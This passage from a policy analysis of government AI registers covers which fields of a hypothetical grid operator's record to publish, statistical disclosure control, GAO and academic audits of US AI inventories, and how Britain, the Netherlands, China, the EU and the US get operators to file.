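Secrecy gives the utilities time to install a fix, but perhaps not much. The British agency described the recent attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not novel, and an attacker who can probe networks cheaply has less need for a list. Some of the information may already be public, since suppliers often advertise their customers and public utilities publish contracts. A compiled list still saves an attacker work, which is why the US government worried more about an online database of accident estimates than about paper copies.

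But the people who bear the risk of a failure also lack information. The invented electricity operator has never tested its eight-hour manual fallback for more than three hours. A dialysis clinic on that grid might keep only six hours of diesel because nobody has told it that a longer power cut is plausible. The neighbouring operator that is supposed to take over doesn't know that the two may rely on the same model.

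Secrecy can also protect a regulator that fails to act. If it learns of a weak fallback and never orders a longer drill, people outside won't know to complain. The hypothetical operator may put off paying for a longer drill too, since its customers can't compare it with a better-prepared operator.

The arguments for publication and for confidentiality are persuasive about different facts. An attacker benefits most from knowing the system's version, data centre and approval limits. A clinic doesn't need those details, but it does need to know how long a power cut could last. An attacker could make some use of that figure too, so there is a good case for giving it to the clinic directly instead of publishing it on a website.

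### Delay, totals and accredited access

A registry has several options between publishing a fact immediately and never publishing it, and the simplest is to delay publication. The invented operator's software version is sensitive while the operator is running it, but much less so a year after the operator has switched to another product. Researchers could still use it then to study which products caused trouble. The delay should run from the date of replacement, because a utility may keep the same control software for 15 years.

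The registry can also publish totals instead of individual figures, but a total can reveal those figures. If two competing hospital chains in the North region use AI to read scans, and the registry publishes only their combined figure of 13,500 scans a month, each chain can subtract its own number to find its rival's. A chain that read 9,000 scans would learn that the other read 4,500.

Adding a third operator to the total hides the others' figures only if it is large enough. If a small clinic adds 100 scans, the total becomes 13,600. The second chain can subtract its own 4,500 and get 9,100, only 1.1% above the first chain's true figure of 9,000.

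Statistical offices often use a test called the p% rule to catch this. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest figures, the office publishes the total only if:

T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p ÷ 100) × x₁

With p set at 10, the operators other than the two largest would together have to contribute at least 900 scans. The clinic contributes 100, so the registry should withhold the total.

Leaving one cell blank may still not be enough. Suppose the registry hides the North's figure but publishes 22,000 for the East, 31,400 for the South, 18,000 for the West and 85,000 for the country. Anyone can subtract the three regions from the national total and recover 13,600. The registry has to hide a second region or merge the North with a neighbour. Monthly updates create a similar problem. If a new operator starts filing in March and little else changes, the increase since February is roughly that operator's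 figure.

Small counts of people need protection too. A registry could report two detained patients as "fewer than ten", provided that readers couldn't work out the exact number from other totals.

Researchers sometimes need the exact figures. A registry could accredit them, have them sign a confidentiality agreement and work on the registry's computers, and check their results before release. They could then test whether utilities that hold drills more often have shorter power cuts. The empty reading rooms suggest that inconvenient access puts researchers off, so secure remote access would probably attract more of them than a desk in the capital.

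A registry should show where it has withheld information. If a field is labelled "withheld for security", readers won't mistake it for one the operator forgot to fill in. If the whole entry is secret, the registry can add it to a published count, such as "14 entries withheld, 9 of them for infrastructure".

### Who should see the invented operator's record

The table assigns each field of the invented operator's record to an access tier. The operator's name would be public, and the regulator would see everything. "Affected organisations" are those that have to plan for a failure, such as hospitals, emergency planners and neighbouring grid operators.

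| Field | Access tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Critical function | Public | Attackers already know who balances the grid |
| Industry code | Public | Business registers already show it |
| Decisions | Public | A monthly total shows scale but not how to interfere |
| People the function serves | Public | Residents need it to judge how much harm a fault could do |
| Share of the function's work | Public | It shows reliance on AI without revealing a weak point |
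| Allowed without approval | Regulator | An intruder could keep each false instruction below 20 megawatts to avoid review |
| Carried out without approval | Public | The percentage doesn't show which adjustments escape review |
| Rejected on review | Public | It helps show whether staff intervene, and embarrassment is no reason to hide it |
| Reversed afterwards | Public | It shows how often staff undo an adjustment that took effect |
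| Shortest time to intervene | Accredited researchers | They can compare operators with it, but an intruder would learn how fast to act |
| Autonomy level | Public | It is too coarse to help an attacker |
| Supplier and product | Regulator; public one year after replacement | A current list would match a known flaw to its targets |
| Underlying model | Regulator | One flaw could expose many operators |
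| Shared components | Regulator | The entry identifies a data centre to attack |
| Manual fallback | Affected organisations | Hospitals can plan their backup power, but an attacker would learn how long to keep the AI offline |
| Last drill | Affected organisations | The details show which conditions staff have never practised |
| Plan after eight hours | Affected organisations | The neighbour has to prepare, but an attacker would learn of a second target |

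The public would see nine of the 17 fields in full and could see simpler versions of some others. The entry could include the rule that a person must approve every shutdown, but leave out the 20-megawatt limit. It could also show whether the last drill met the regulator's minimum standard. If the operator failed, the regulator could give it a few months to hold a better drill before publishing the result. The registry could publish the largest number of operators that rely on any one model, without naming the model or the operators.

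Some of these choices are debatable. Procurement rules may already have made the supplier's name public, in which case leaving it out of the registry only stops people from finding every supplier in a single list. Hospitals could leak the fallback figure, though they are easier to vet than everyone within six miles. A person who relies on a ventilator at home is not an organisation, so the regulator could build a separate tool for them, similar to the chemical address tool, that takes an address and recommends how many hours of backup power to keep.

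Any law that creates these tiers must also let the regulator warn people. INFCIRC/153 bars the IAEA from passing on what it learns to any outside organisation or person. If legislators copied that clause, the regulator could discover that the hypothetical operator and its neighbour rely on the same model but not be allowed to tell either of them.

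## How complete and accurate government AI registers are

A hospital that plans its backup power around a register entry needs the entry to exist and to be filled in, correct and up to date. Each of these requirements calls for a different check.

### Four faults and how to find them

Auditors found all four faults at the IRS, the US tax service. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the agency's internal inventory, which listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025.

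GAO's auditors had to read other documents and interview officials to find systems missing from the inventory. They learned that the IRS had contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases and had listed none of them.

Missing answers are the easiest flaw to find because a computer can count blank fields. More than a quarter of the IRS entries lacked an explanation of how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency.

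Software can catch contradictory answers in a register, such as a start date that falls after the retirement date, but someone has to compare the other answers with outside evidence because the wrong ones look just like the right ones. For example, the IRS deleted some entries after realising that they did not involve AI, which no automatic check would have shown.

Register entries that were once accurate can become outdated. The IRS listed nine AI uses as retired and 14 as paused, but GAO thought the true numbers could be higher because of cuts at the agency in 2025. One research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and by June the IRS had not asked its offices for updates that year. Showing when each entry was last confirmed would help readers spot outdated ones.

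New systems can also take a long time to appear in an inventory. In November 2022 the IRS began work on a tool to identify users of its systems who might be insider threats, but it did not enter the inventory until June 2025. Another 43 uses began before the first public inventory in August 2022 but were missing from the internal inventory until 2023 or later.

Outsiders could not have found most of these problems. The IRS published 49 AI uses in December 2024, when its internal inventory listed 107. Agencies may withhold some uses, so a reader who notices a missing system can't tell whether the agency withheld it or forgot to list it.

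### Fifteen faulty inventories out of 20

An earlier audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 20 civilian agencies that had reported 1,241 AI uses for fiscal year 2022. Five agencies gave full information for every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data.

Agencies did not give the project's stage in 346 entries, and in another 151 they gave a stage that was not on the official list. Veterans Affairs, for example, wrote "FDA approved" and explained that none of the options fitted and there was no "other". Nine agencies included a total of 277 research projects that the rules excluded. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. Four agencies had duplicate entries.

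Many of these mistakes made the inventory too long. Research that the instructions excluded alone made up 22% of all entries. GAO compared the inventories with the instructions but did not search the agencies for AI they had left out. Its figure of 15 out of 20 therefore measures how well agencies followed the instructions, not how many systems were missing.

GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories, and it still lists all 15 recommendations as open. Its notes on them date from 2024, so they provide little information about the latest inventories.

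More recent evidence is mixed. Agencies now leave fewer required answers blank. Das and colleagues found that the share left blank on the question about who developed a system fell from about one in five in 2024 to under 3% in 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also reports that the number of participating agencies rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025.

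A whole agency can still be missing. The Small Business Administration told GAO in the 2023 review that it had no AI uses. GAO later found that the agency had published none of the required inventories from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses, all at an early stage. That was two months after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

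### Following the same system from year to year

Das and colleagues compared the US inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which had 710, 2,133 and 3,611 entries respectively. A single inventory can show blanks, and comparing several can also show which answers have changed or disappeared.

Identifiers were no help in linking entries for the same system because the 2024 file had none, the other two files used different identifier formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had no identifier. Most links between 2024 and 2025 relied on titles, which were the same or almost the same in 1,162 of the 1,332 pairs.

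Software gave each remaining pair within an agency a score from 0 to 1:

Score = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × office similarity

The software then proposed the best set of one-to-one matches, and a researcher reviewed the 186 that scored high enough and accepted 170.

The similarity score could not have replaced the reviewer, because pairs with nearly equal scores needed different decisions. The reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51, as the same system. The reviewer rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48 mostly because their titles share two words. Permanent identifiers would have settled both cases without scoring or review.

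The links seem reliable. The researchers could link 144 uses from 2023 to 2025 both directly and through 2024, and the two links agreed for 143 of them. But the method is more likely to link systems whose names stayed similar. If agencies tend to rename a system when they change it substantially, the study will have missed some of the largest changes.

### The 44 uses that left the top category

Among the linked entries, agencies had classified 272 uses as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, they classified 228 of these as high-impact AI, 16 as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" and 28 as "not high-impact". For the 44 uses in the last two groups, about one in six, agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals.

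Brookings matched entries only by agency and name, and found 32 downgrades and 175 uses that stayed in the top category. That is almost the same rate that Das and colleagues found, so the result does not seem to depend on how they linked the entries.

Some of the downgrades may be correct. The government revised its criteria between the two inventories, and an agency may have looked at a system more carefully the second time. But readers often can't tell, because agencies must give a reason when they label a use "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" but not when they label it "not high-impact". Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses they moved straight to "not high-impact".

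Even the required reasons were often uninformative. The 2025 inventory contained 109 reasons but only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence, a restatement of the official definition, for all 32 of its reasons. One of these was for LexisNexis Accurint, whose outputs the department described identically in 2024 and 2025. The department left the question about an impact assessment blank for Accurint in 2024 and no longer had to answer it in 2025. An automatic check for missing answers would therefore have flagged Accurint in 2024 and passed it in 2025, although the department had supplied nothing new.

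Comparing similar systems can reveal doubtful classifications. Veterans Affairs uses two related products, Vivid iq and Vivid E80/E90/E95, and classified both as rights- and safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it reported the same output for both, but classified only Vivid iq as high-impact. The hospitals may use them differently, but neither entry includes a reason for the different classifications.

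### Two departments behind most of the changes

Agencies must answer the most questions about high-impact uses that are already deployed. They left the question about potential impacts blank in 102 (44.9%) of these entries for 2025. Veterans Affairs filed 94 of the 102. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some required information about risk.

Das and colleagues also looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both years. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

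The question about personal information is an example of how this happened. In 2024 the Justice Department left it blank in every entry that required an answer, and in 2025 it left none blank. Veterans Affairs answered it for nearly all its uses in 2024 but for none of 159 in 2025. Across the government, 102 uses gained an answer and 90 lost one, so the total shows only a net gain of 12.

One entry that lost information was for the Care Assessment Needs Score at Veterans Affairs. In 2024 the department reported that the score used patients' medical conditions, laboratory results and medications, as well as their race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the fields for this information blank, though nothing in the entry suggests that the system had changed.

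Such uniform changes probably come from how a department compiles its return. Somebody may have skipped a column or received new instructions. If so, the changes are fairly easy to fix, because one department could restore dozens of answers at once.

After a compliance deadline in April 2026, Veterans Affairs filled in the risk answers for most of its high-impact uses and moved the others to categories that do not require them. But the consolidated file that Das and colleagues analysed does not distinguish questions an agency never answered from those it answered later, so readers who rely on it will count blanks that the department has since filled.

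Some completed answers also give readers almost no useful information. Agencies left 57.6% of required answers about demographic variables blank in 2024 and 34.5% in 2025, yet the number of entries that named any such variable fell from 65 to 36. Many agencies wrote only that their use of demographic data complied with the law.

Comparisons between years can reveal probable errors too. In 2024 the Interior Department said that 75.4% of its AI uses had an authorization to operate. In 2025 it said that 88.4% did not, and 52 uses linked across the two years switched from yes to no. So many systems are unlikely to have lost their approval in one year. An authorization often covers a larger system that contains the AI, so officials may have read the question differently the second time. Either year's answers could be the misleading ones, and only checking the authorizations would show which.

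### Did the US inventory grow by 105% or 69%?

News reports in April 2026 gave different growth rates for the same inventory. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put the increase at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70%. They compared the 3,611 entries for 2025 with different versions of the 2024 inventory.

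Agencies had to file their 2024 inventories by 16 December. On 17 December, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses at 37 agencies. By 23 January 2025, it listed 2,133 uses at 41 agencies. All 376 added uses came from four agencies that filed late: the Justice Department with 240, Transportation with 66, Education with 54, and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. The Justice Department's filing also raised the number of rights- or safety-impacting uses from 227 to 351.

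The higher baseline is fairer. The figure of 3,611 dates from 14 April 2026, eleven weeks after that year's inventory deadline, so late filers had plenty of time to be included. Comparing it with 1,757 would count the Justice Department as going from no uses to 314, when it had already reported 240.

The early count also understates growth from 2023 to 2024. The inventory had 710 entries in 2023, so it grew by 147% if the 2024 figure is 1,757, but by 200% if it is 2,133.

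NASA's counts distort both growth rates. The agency reported 18 uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that actual use had not changed significantly. NASA had started to include research projects that it previously left out. The 2024 count was also unusually low. NASA had reported 390 uses for fiscal year 2022, so most of the 2025 increase only returned the count to its earlier level. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that officials at NASA and the Energy Department said their totals fell in 2024 because new guidance had clarified the definition of research.

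| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early baseline | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| Early baseline, without NASA | 1,739 | 3,186 | 83.2% |
| Later baseline | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| Later baseline, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |

The Energy Department's total rose from 79 to 340, plausibly also because it counted research differently, though this is unconfirmed. Growth at all the other agencies was about 40%.

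Even the 40% figure measures growth in reported entries, which may not match growth in use. It could understate growth in use because agencies reported everyday commercial AI in a separate file in 2025. It could also overstate it if agencies have become better at finding AI they already had, as the IRS did. Many entries are only plans. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, or about half.

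Officials have also blurred the distinction between AI use and reported AI use. Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, wrote as federal chief information officer that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use" in a year. The inventory showed only that agencies had more than doubled the number of uses they reported.

### Registers in 72 countries

Other countries' registers are harder to assess because few outsiders have audited them. The broadest evidence comes from Das and Guha, who compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They matched each register's questions to a common list of 23 fields and calculated how often organisations had filled in the fields each register contained.

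Average completion ranged from 54.9% in the US inventory to 100% in the registers of Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore. Across all registers, 61.5% of fields were complete in every record that should have had them, while about one in eight fields was less than half complete.

The facts someone would need to challenge a decision were mostly missing because the forms had no fields for them. Only the US register had a field for appeals, and agencies often left it blank. The Netherlands and the US had a field for risks, France and the Netherlands had one for the legal basis, and France and the US had one for external evaluation.

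Das and Guha also compared national registers with international catalogues that cover the same countries. The British register had 133 records and Public Sector Tech Watch, a European catalogue, had 135 for Britain, but the researchers could confirm only six matches. They confirmed nine matches between the Dutch register's 1,507 records and the catalogue's 168 for the Netherlands. Norway had the greatest overlap, with 48 matches. About 74% of the catalogue's Norwegian records were also in the national register, while 27% of the register's records were in the catalogue.

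Low overlap could mean that both lists miss many systems, but it could also result from the lists' different rules. About 41% of the European catalogue's records were pilots, for example, while 91% of the Dutch register's were systems in operation. The researchers may also have missed matches where two lists described the same system under different names. The fish-counting method used earlier to reconcile suppliers' and deployers' lists would give an estimate of about 3,000 British systems from these figures, but differing rules and missed matches make that number close to meaningless.

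### Why a short form can look more complete

Argentina's perfect score is less impressive than it seems, because its register has only five of the 23 fields. The US inventory has 21. If every record had to answer every question, the average Argentine record would contain five answers and the average US record about 11.5:

21 × 0.549 ≈ 11.5

Measured against all 23 fields, Argentina would score 22% and the US 50%, so the US record would give a reader more than twice as much information despite its much lower completion rate. The true US figure is probably lower, because not every question is required for every US entry, but the example shows how much the result depends on the denominator.

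A government can raise its completion rate by deleting the questions that agencies avoid. Suppose a form has ten questions, and all agencies answer nine of them but only 20% answer the tenth, about appeals. The completion rate is 92%. Removing the tenth question raises the rate to 100%, but readers lose the only information they had about appeals.

Reclassification has a similar effect. When an agency moves a use out of the top category, it removes several questions from the denominator, often ones it had left blank. Agencies had to answer the question about impact assessments in both years for only 26 of the 1,332 linked uses.

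A registry can avoid this problem by publishing the completion rate for each question and the number of records in which an answer was required. It should also keep a fixed list of important facts and report how many of them the average record contains, whether or not the current form covers them all.

### Remedies and what they cost

Permanent identifiers should come first, because they make the other remedies much easier. According to FedScoop, agencies are already supposed to have identifiers, but some don't maintain them. At ten minutes each, assigning the 704 missing identifiers would take about 117 hours. Systems that agencies merge or split would need more care. If an agency replaced one claims assistant with three tools, each new entry should include the old assistant's identifier. Agencies should never reuse a retired identifier.

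A register with version history keeps every earlier answer, with its dates, and a log of changes to the questions. The Hurricane Score, a Homeland Security tool that could affect how strict the requirements on a person are, shows why this is useful. In its 2024 entry, the department named false positives and bias as risks and reported an established process for contesting an outcome. In its 2025 entry, it mentioned only false positives and said the law precluded an appeal. The department retired the tool in July 2026. A lawyer challenging a 2024 decision would need the 2024 entry and could easily miss it by looking only at the latest inventory.

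Storing old versions takes little space, since even 3,611 entries fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. It is harder to deal with details that may become sensitive after publication. The registry's operators would need a way to remove them from every version and mark where they had been. Agencies may also dislike showing their old mistakes, but auditors need to see them.

Explaining reclassifications would take agencies little time because there are few cases. At an hour each, the 44 downgrades would have taken just over one working week of staff time across the whole government. Das and colleagues recommend that an agency give the old and new categories, the responsible office and the evidence it considered, and say whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. To discourage stock explanations, registry staff could flag any reason an agency uses more than once and ask whether it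 fits each system.

Codes for blanks would extend the label for withheld fields to other missing answers. At present, agencies leave cells empty or write things like "N/A", "TBD" and "REDACTED", and Das and colleagues had to write rules to sort them. A registry could offer five choices:

- not yet answered
- update pending
- no longer required
- withheld by law
- not applicable

Each field would need one more menu, and staff would need some training. An agency could still choose "update pending" every year to avoid a difficult question, so the code should require the agency to give a date by which it will answer.

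Sample audits cost the most, but no other remedy can reliably detect a wrong answer that looks plausible. GAO's work on the IRS took almost two years, though it also covered staffing and strategy. A narrower audit could compare 100 random entries with contracts, system settings and what staff say, which would take 100 working days at one day per entry. If 20 of those entries contained a serious error, the share in the whole register would probably be between 12% and 28%. Checking 400 entries would halve the margin of error but take four times as long.

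An audit of this kind would not find missing systems, because its sample would come from the register. Finding those would still require visits to randomly chosen organisations. GAO also recommended that the IRS set up its own quality checks and tell staff more clearly what belongs in the inventory, and the IRS agreed to both. Internal checks are cheaper and could leave outside auditors more time for the mistakes that an agency has a reason to overlook.

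Auditors with little money should start with the entries where a mistake could do the most harm. In the US, those would be at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses and accounts for most of the blank answers about those uses' potential impacts.

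## Getting operators to file

Operators rarely benefit from filing entries in a public register. An entry takes hours to write and may attract awkward questions, and operators that don't file often face no consequences. Governments have tried to get more of them to file through persuasion, legal duties, public criticism and rules that keep unregistered systems off the market.

### Britain's slow start

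Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was voluntary when the government published it in November 2021, and public bodies mostly ignored it. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to file, but the Guardian reported that November that the register described only nine systems and that no department had added one since the announcement. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, counted 33 records in January 2025 and criticised the slow progress that March.

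The government then promised to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the government kept this promise and that the register had 125 records by April 2026. Das and Guha found 133 that summer.

Most of the growth in records came after journalists and members of parliament had published embarrassing counts and ministers had set a date. Penalties can't explain the rise, because no department risked a fine. The announcement alone doesn't explain it, because departments then filed no new records for nine months. This delay may be why accounts differ on when the duty began. Peljto and colleagues give 2024, when the government announced it, and the OECD article gives 2025, when departments were filing.

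The promise also covered less than the duty to file. It left out the public bodies attached to departments, although those bodies have to file too, and a department could keep the promise even if it had overlooked a tool in March 2025. Nobody has published a count of the tools in use, so the 133 records could cover most of them or a small fraction.

### What Dutch auditors found

The Dutch government has relied more on persuasion. It told parliament that it encourages public bodies to register high-risk systems, partly by contacting them directly, according to a document from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate.

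In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) reported that 70 central government organisations had used or were using 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the national register. Members of the senate later mistakenly quoted this as the share of high-risk systems. The figure is not a compliance rate either, because, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes, not every AI system had to be registered. The 433 included 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had stopped using.

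The auditors' figures still show that some important systems were missing from the register. The full report, published under the court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, says the organisations rated 30 systems as high-risk. Only 5% of the 433 systems were registered, which is at most 23 after allowing for rounding. At least seven high-risk systems were therefore missing, even if every registered system was high-risk.

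The number of high-risk systems may be higher than 30. The auditors warned that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower rating, because the high-risk label triggers the AI Act's strict requirements. Tying registration to the same label adds to that incentive. The auditors also relied on what the organisations told them and interviewed only 11 of the 70, according to slides by Algemene Rekenkamer (2024).

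Parliament has since asked each ministry for a plan to register algorithms with a significant impact, in addition to high-risk AI. In its reply of July 2025, the prime minister's ministry (Ministerie van Algemene Zaken's *Brief van de Minister-President, Minister van Algemene Zaken* (2025)) reported one algorithm in the register. A month later the cabinet conceded that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web (2025).

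In Das and Guha's comparison, the Dutch register has 1,507 records, more than eleven times as many as the British one. The Dutch register also accepts entries from municipalities, so its greater length doesn't show that persuasion works better than a duty to file. More than half of Dutch municipalities had still registered nothing, according to a study by Nieuwenhuizen that Peljto and colleagues describe. Those that did file benefited because officials had to think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. But an organisation discovers this benefit only by filing, so it is unlikely to persuade one that has never tried.

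### Duties without penalties, and naming those who ignore them

The US executive order of December 2020 set no penalty for agencies that published no inventory, and many were slow to comply. Two years later, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* that roughly half or more of the agencies they examined had not published one. The Small Business Administration went without one for four years.

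Participation is much better now, with 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory. One likely reason is that the White House budget office combines the agencies' files and publishes the number of agencies included, so a missing agency is easier to notice. When agencies posted their files on their own websites, someone had to search dozens of sites to find out which agencies had not filed.

Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, many of the statements were hard to find or not very informative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes an independent website that labels each agency "published", "not yet" or "exempt" and saves successive versions of the statements. Its makers warn that their software can miss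 pages and that the labels are their best reading of each agency's obligations. A government should therefore give non-filers a week or two to reply before naming them.

Publishing the names of operators that fail to file costs little, but it works only if someone knows who should have filed. Government departments are easy to identify, and electricity operators are fairly easy because they usually need a licence. Employers that use AI to sort job applications are almost impossible to identify because no list of them exists. In a licensed industry, the regulator could require every company to file either its entries or a statement that it uses no AI, and publish the names of companies that have filed neither.

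### Keeping unregistered systems off the market

China goes furthest in making registration a condition of doing business. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details, including a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety, within ten working days of launching the service. If the file is complete, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issues a registration number that the company must display on its website or app. If a company refuses to comply, officials can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform, but they can also order it to suspend updates.

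For generative AI services, such as chatbots, filing works more like a licence. Since August 2023, those that could influence public opinion have needed a security assessment as well as a filing. In practice, officials examine the model, including its answers on political subjects, before the company may offer it to the public. The regulator counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024.

Companies have a strong reason to file when they can't launch without doing so. But in China, the officials who keep the list also decide what the public may use, so filing also serves censorship. China's generative AI rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not produce a record of AI that runs a power grid. Das and Guha left China's filing system out of their comparison because they found a page for looking up entries but no official release of the data.

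The EU separates registration from approval but makes it hard to sell an unregistered system. If a provider has not registered a high-risk system that belongs in the EU database, the national authority must order it to register, and can restrict or withdraw the system if the provider still refuses. Public authorities may not use such a system if they find it is not in the database. A provider that wants government customers would therefore lose sales before it paid a fine.

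The maximum fine for failing to register is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A large provider with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a small or medium-sized one with a turnover of €20 million could face up to €600,000.

These penalties have two weak points. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this fine to providers that fail to register a high-risk system, but not to those that fail to register a system they have judged exempt from the category. Each country has to set its own penalty for the second failure, unless the provider misclassified the system on purpose to avoid the rules. Each country also decides whether public authorities, the only deployers that have to register, can be fined at all. Nobody knows yet how well any of this will work, because the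 duties probably won't start before December 2027.

Fines suit failures to file, which account for nearly all of EPA's penalties under the Toxics Release Inventory, because an authority that finds an unregistered system in use already has most of the evidence it needs.

### Conditions on use, contracts and budgets

A government can also make registration a condition of its own decisions. US agencies had until April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. The threat of losing a system evidently prompted officials at Veterans Affairs to supply most of the department's missing risk answers after the deadline, but it also gave them a reason to reclassify the other uses.

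A finance ministry could refuse to fund an AI project until it was in the register, and a city could withhold a supplier's last payment until the supplier had filled in its part of the form. This would add little work, since officials already check paperwork before they pay. But nobody seems to have measured whether withholding money increases filing, and it would miss private operators with no public contracts and AI added in a free update.

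### What filing costs and who pays most

Writing an entry takes little time. At the upper estimate of five hours each, all 133 British records would have taken 665 hours, about two-fifths of one official's working year. This excludes the time needed to find the tools and gather the facts, which could easily be longer. Still, it suggests that the length of the form was not the reason for departments failing to file.

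For small organisations, the main burden may be finding out what the rules require. Nancy Klinefelter's ceramics firm spent much of its time on the EPA's lead rule trying to understand it. Understanding a rule takes about as long for a firm with one AI system as for a firm with sixty.

Suppose an organisation needs 30 hours to learn the rules and five hours for each entry. A clinic with one AI system would spend 35 hours on its entry. A hospital chain with 60 systems would spend 330 hours, or 5.5 for each entry. The clinic would spend more than six times as long per entry, and it may have to take a nurse or manager away from other work.

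The usual remedy is a short form, but this can remove the only figures available for a town, as EPA's expansion of one in 2006 showed. For AI in critical functions, it is safer to shorten the form by removing facts that someone else already has. For example, a bank that has listed a software supplier under DORA could give that entry's reference number instead of typing the details again.

Suppliers could complete the technical fields. The maker of a triage system used by 300 clinics would enter the underlying model, its version and the data centre once, and each clinic would only confirm that it uses the product. A supplier's mistake would appear in all 300 entries, but one correction would fix them all. Each clinic would still have to say what the system may do without a doctor's approval, because the supplier can't know that.

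Neither remedy reduces the time operators spend working out whether they have to register a system. A telephone line and a page of examples for each industry would probably help a clinic more than removing three questions.

### The attempt to end greenhouse gas reporting

Even a registry with thousands of filers can lose political support. Congress required the rule behind the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in a spending law for 2008, and EPA issued it under the Clean Air Act (EPA, 2025). About 8,200 large emitters have to report (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). But in September 2025, EPA proposed to end the reporting requirement for 46 of the 47 categories the program covers.

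EPA (2025) announced savings of "up to $2.4 billion". It also told Manufacturing Dive that the programme had "no material impact on improving human health and the environment". That claim is hard to reconcile with Tomar's finding that publication led facilities to cut their emissions.

Many companies objected to the proposal, arguing that they needed the data to meet foreign governments' requirements and to show customers that their products were relatively clean, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. At least nine state programmes also draw on the federal greenhouse gas reporting rule.

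Some of the same companies wanted the programme to reveal less. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) uses documents released under freedom of information law to show that oil and gas companies publicly defended the programme while lobbying to weaken its methane rules. A revised method would have raised their reported emissions. One consultant predicted an increase of about 16%, and another predicted that some companies' figures would be four to ten times as high. Companies may well support a registry that makes them look good, then turn against it when more accurate measurements make them look worse.

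By early December 2026, EPA had neither completed the repeal nor collected the data for 2025. In February it moved the deadline from 31 March to 30 October, as the National Association of Manufacturers had requested, according to the association's *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*. Environmental groups challenged the delay in court in April (Bloomberg Government, *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay*, 2026). In October, EPA (2026) moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, and said the extra time would let companies benefit from any changes it made for 2025. Some of the reports may therefore never fall due, and the postponements have already had much the same effect as a repeal for anyone who needs current figures.

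### What helps a registry last

A statute protects reporting better if it specifies who must report. The 2008 law did not stop EPA from proposing to drop almost every category. The exception was oil and gas, because the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 specifically requires that industry to report. Even this protection may be temporary. Congress has postponed the related methane charge until 2034, and EPA has proposed suspending oil and gas reporting until then, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). A law on AI deployment should therefore name the functions it covers and set an annual filing date, so that an agency can't remove a function or postpone the date by itself.

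The Advancing American AI Act requires the US AI inventory for only five years, so that duty will expire around the beginning of 2028 unless Congress renews it. The executive order behind the inventory would remain, but a president can quickly revoke it.

Three proposals from members of Congress, none enacted as of December 2026, would apply to the companies that develop AI models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would create a deployment registry or require a hospital or an electricity operator to report where it uses a model.

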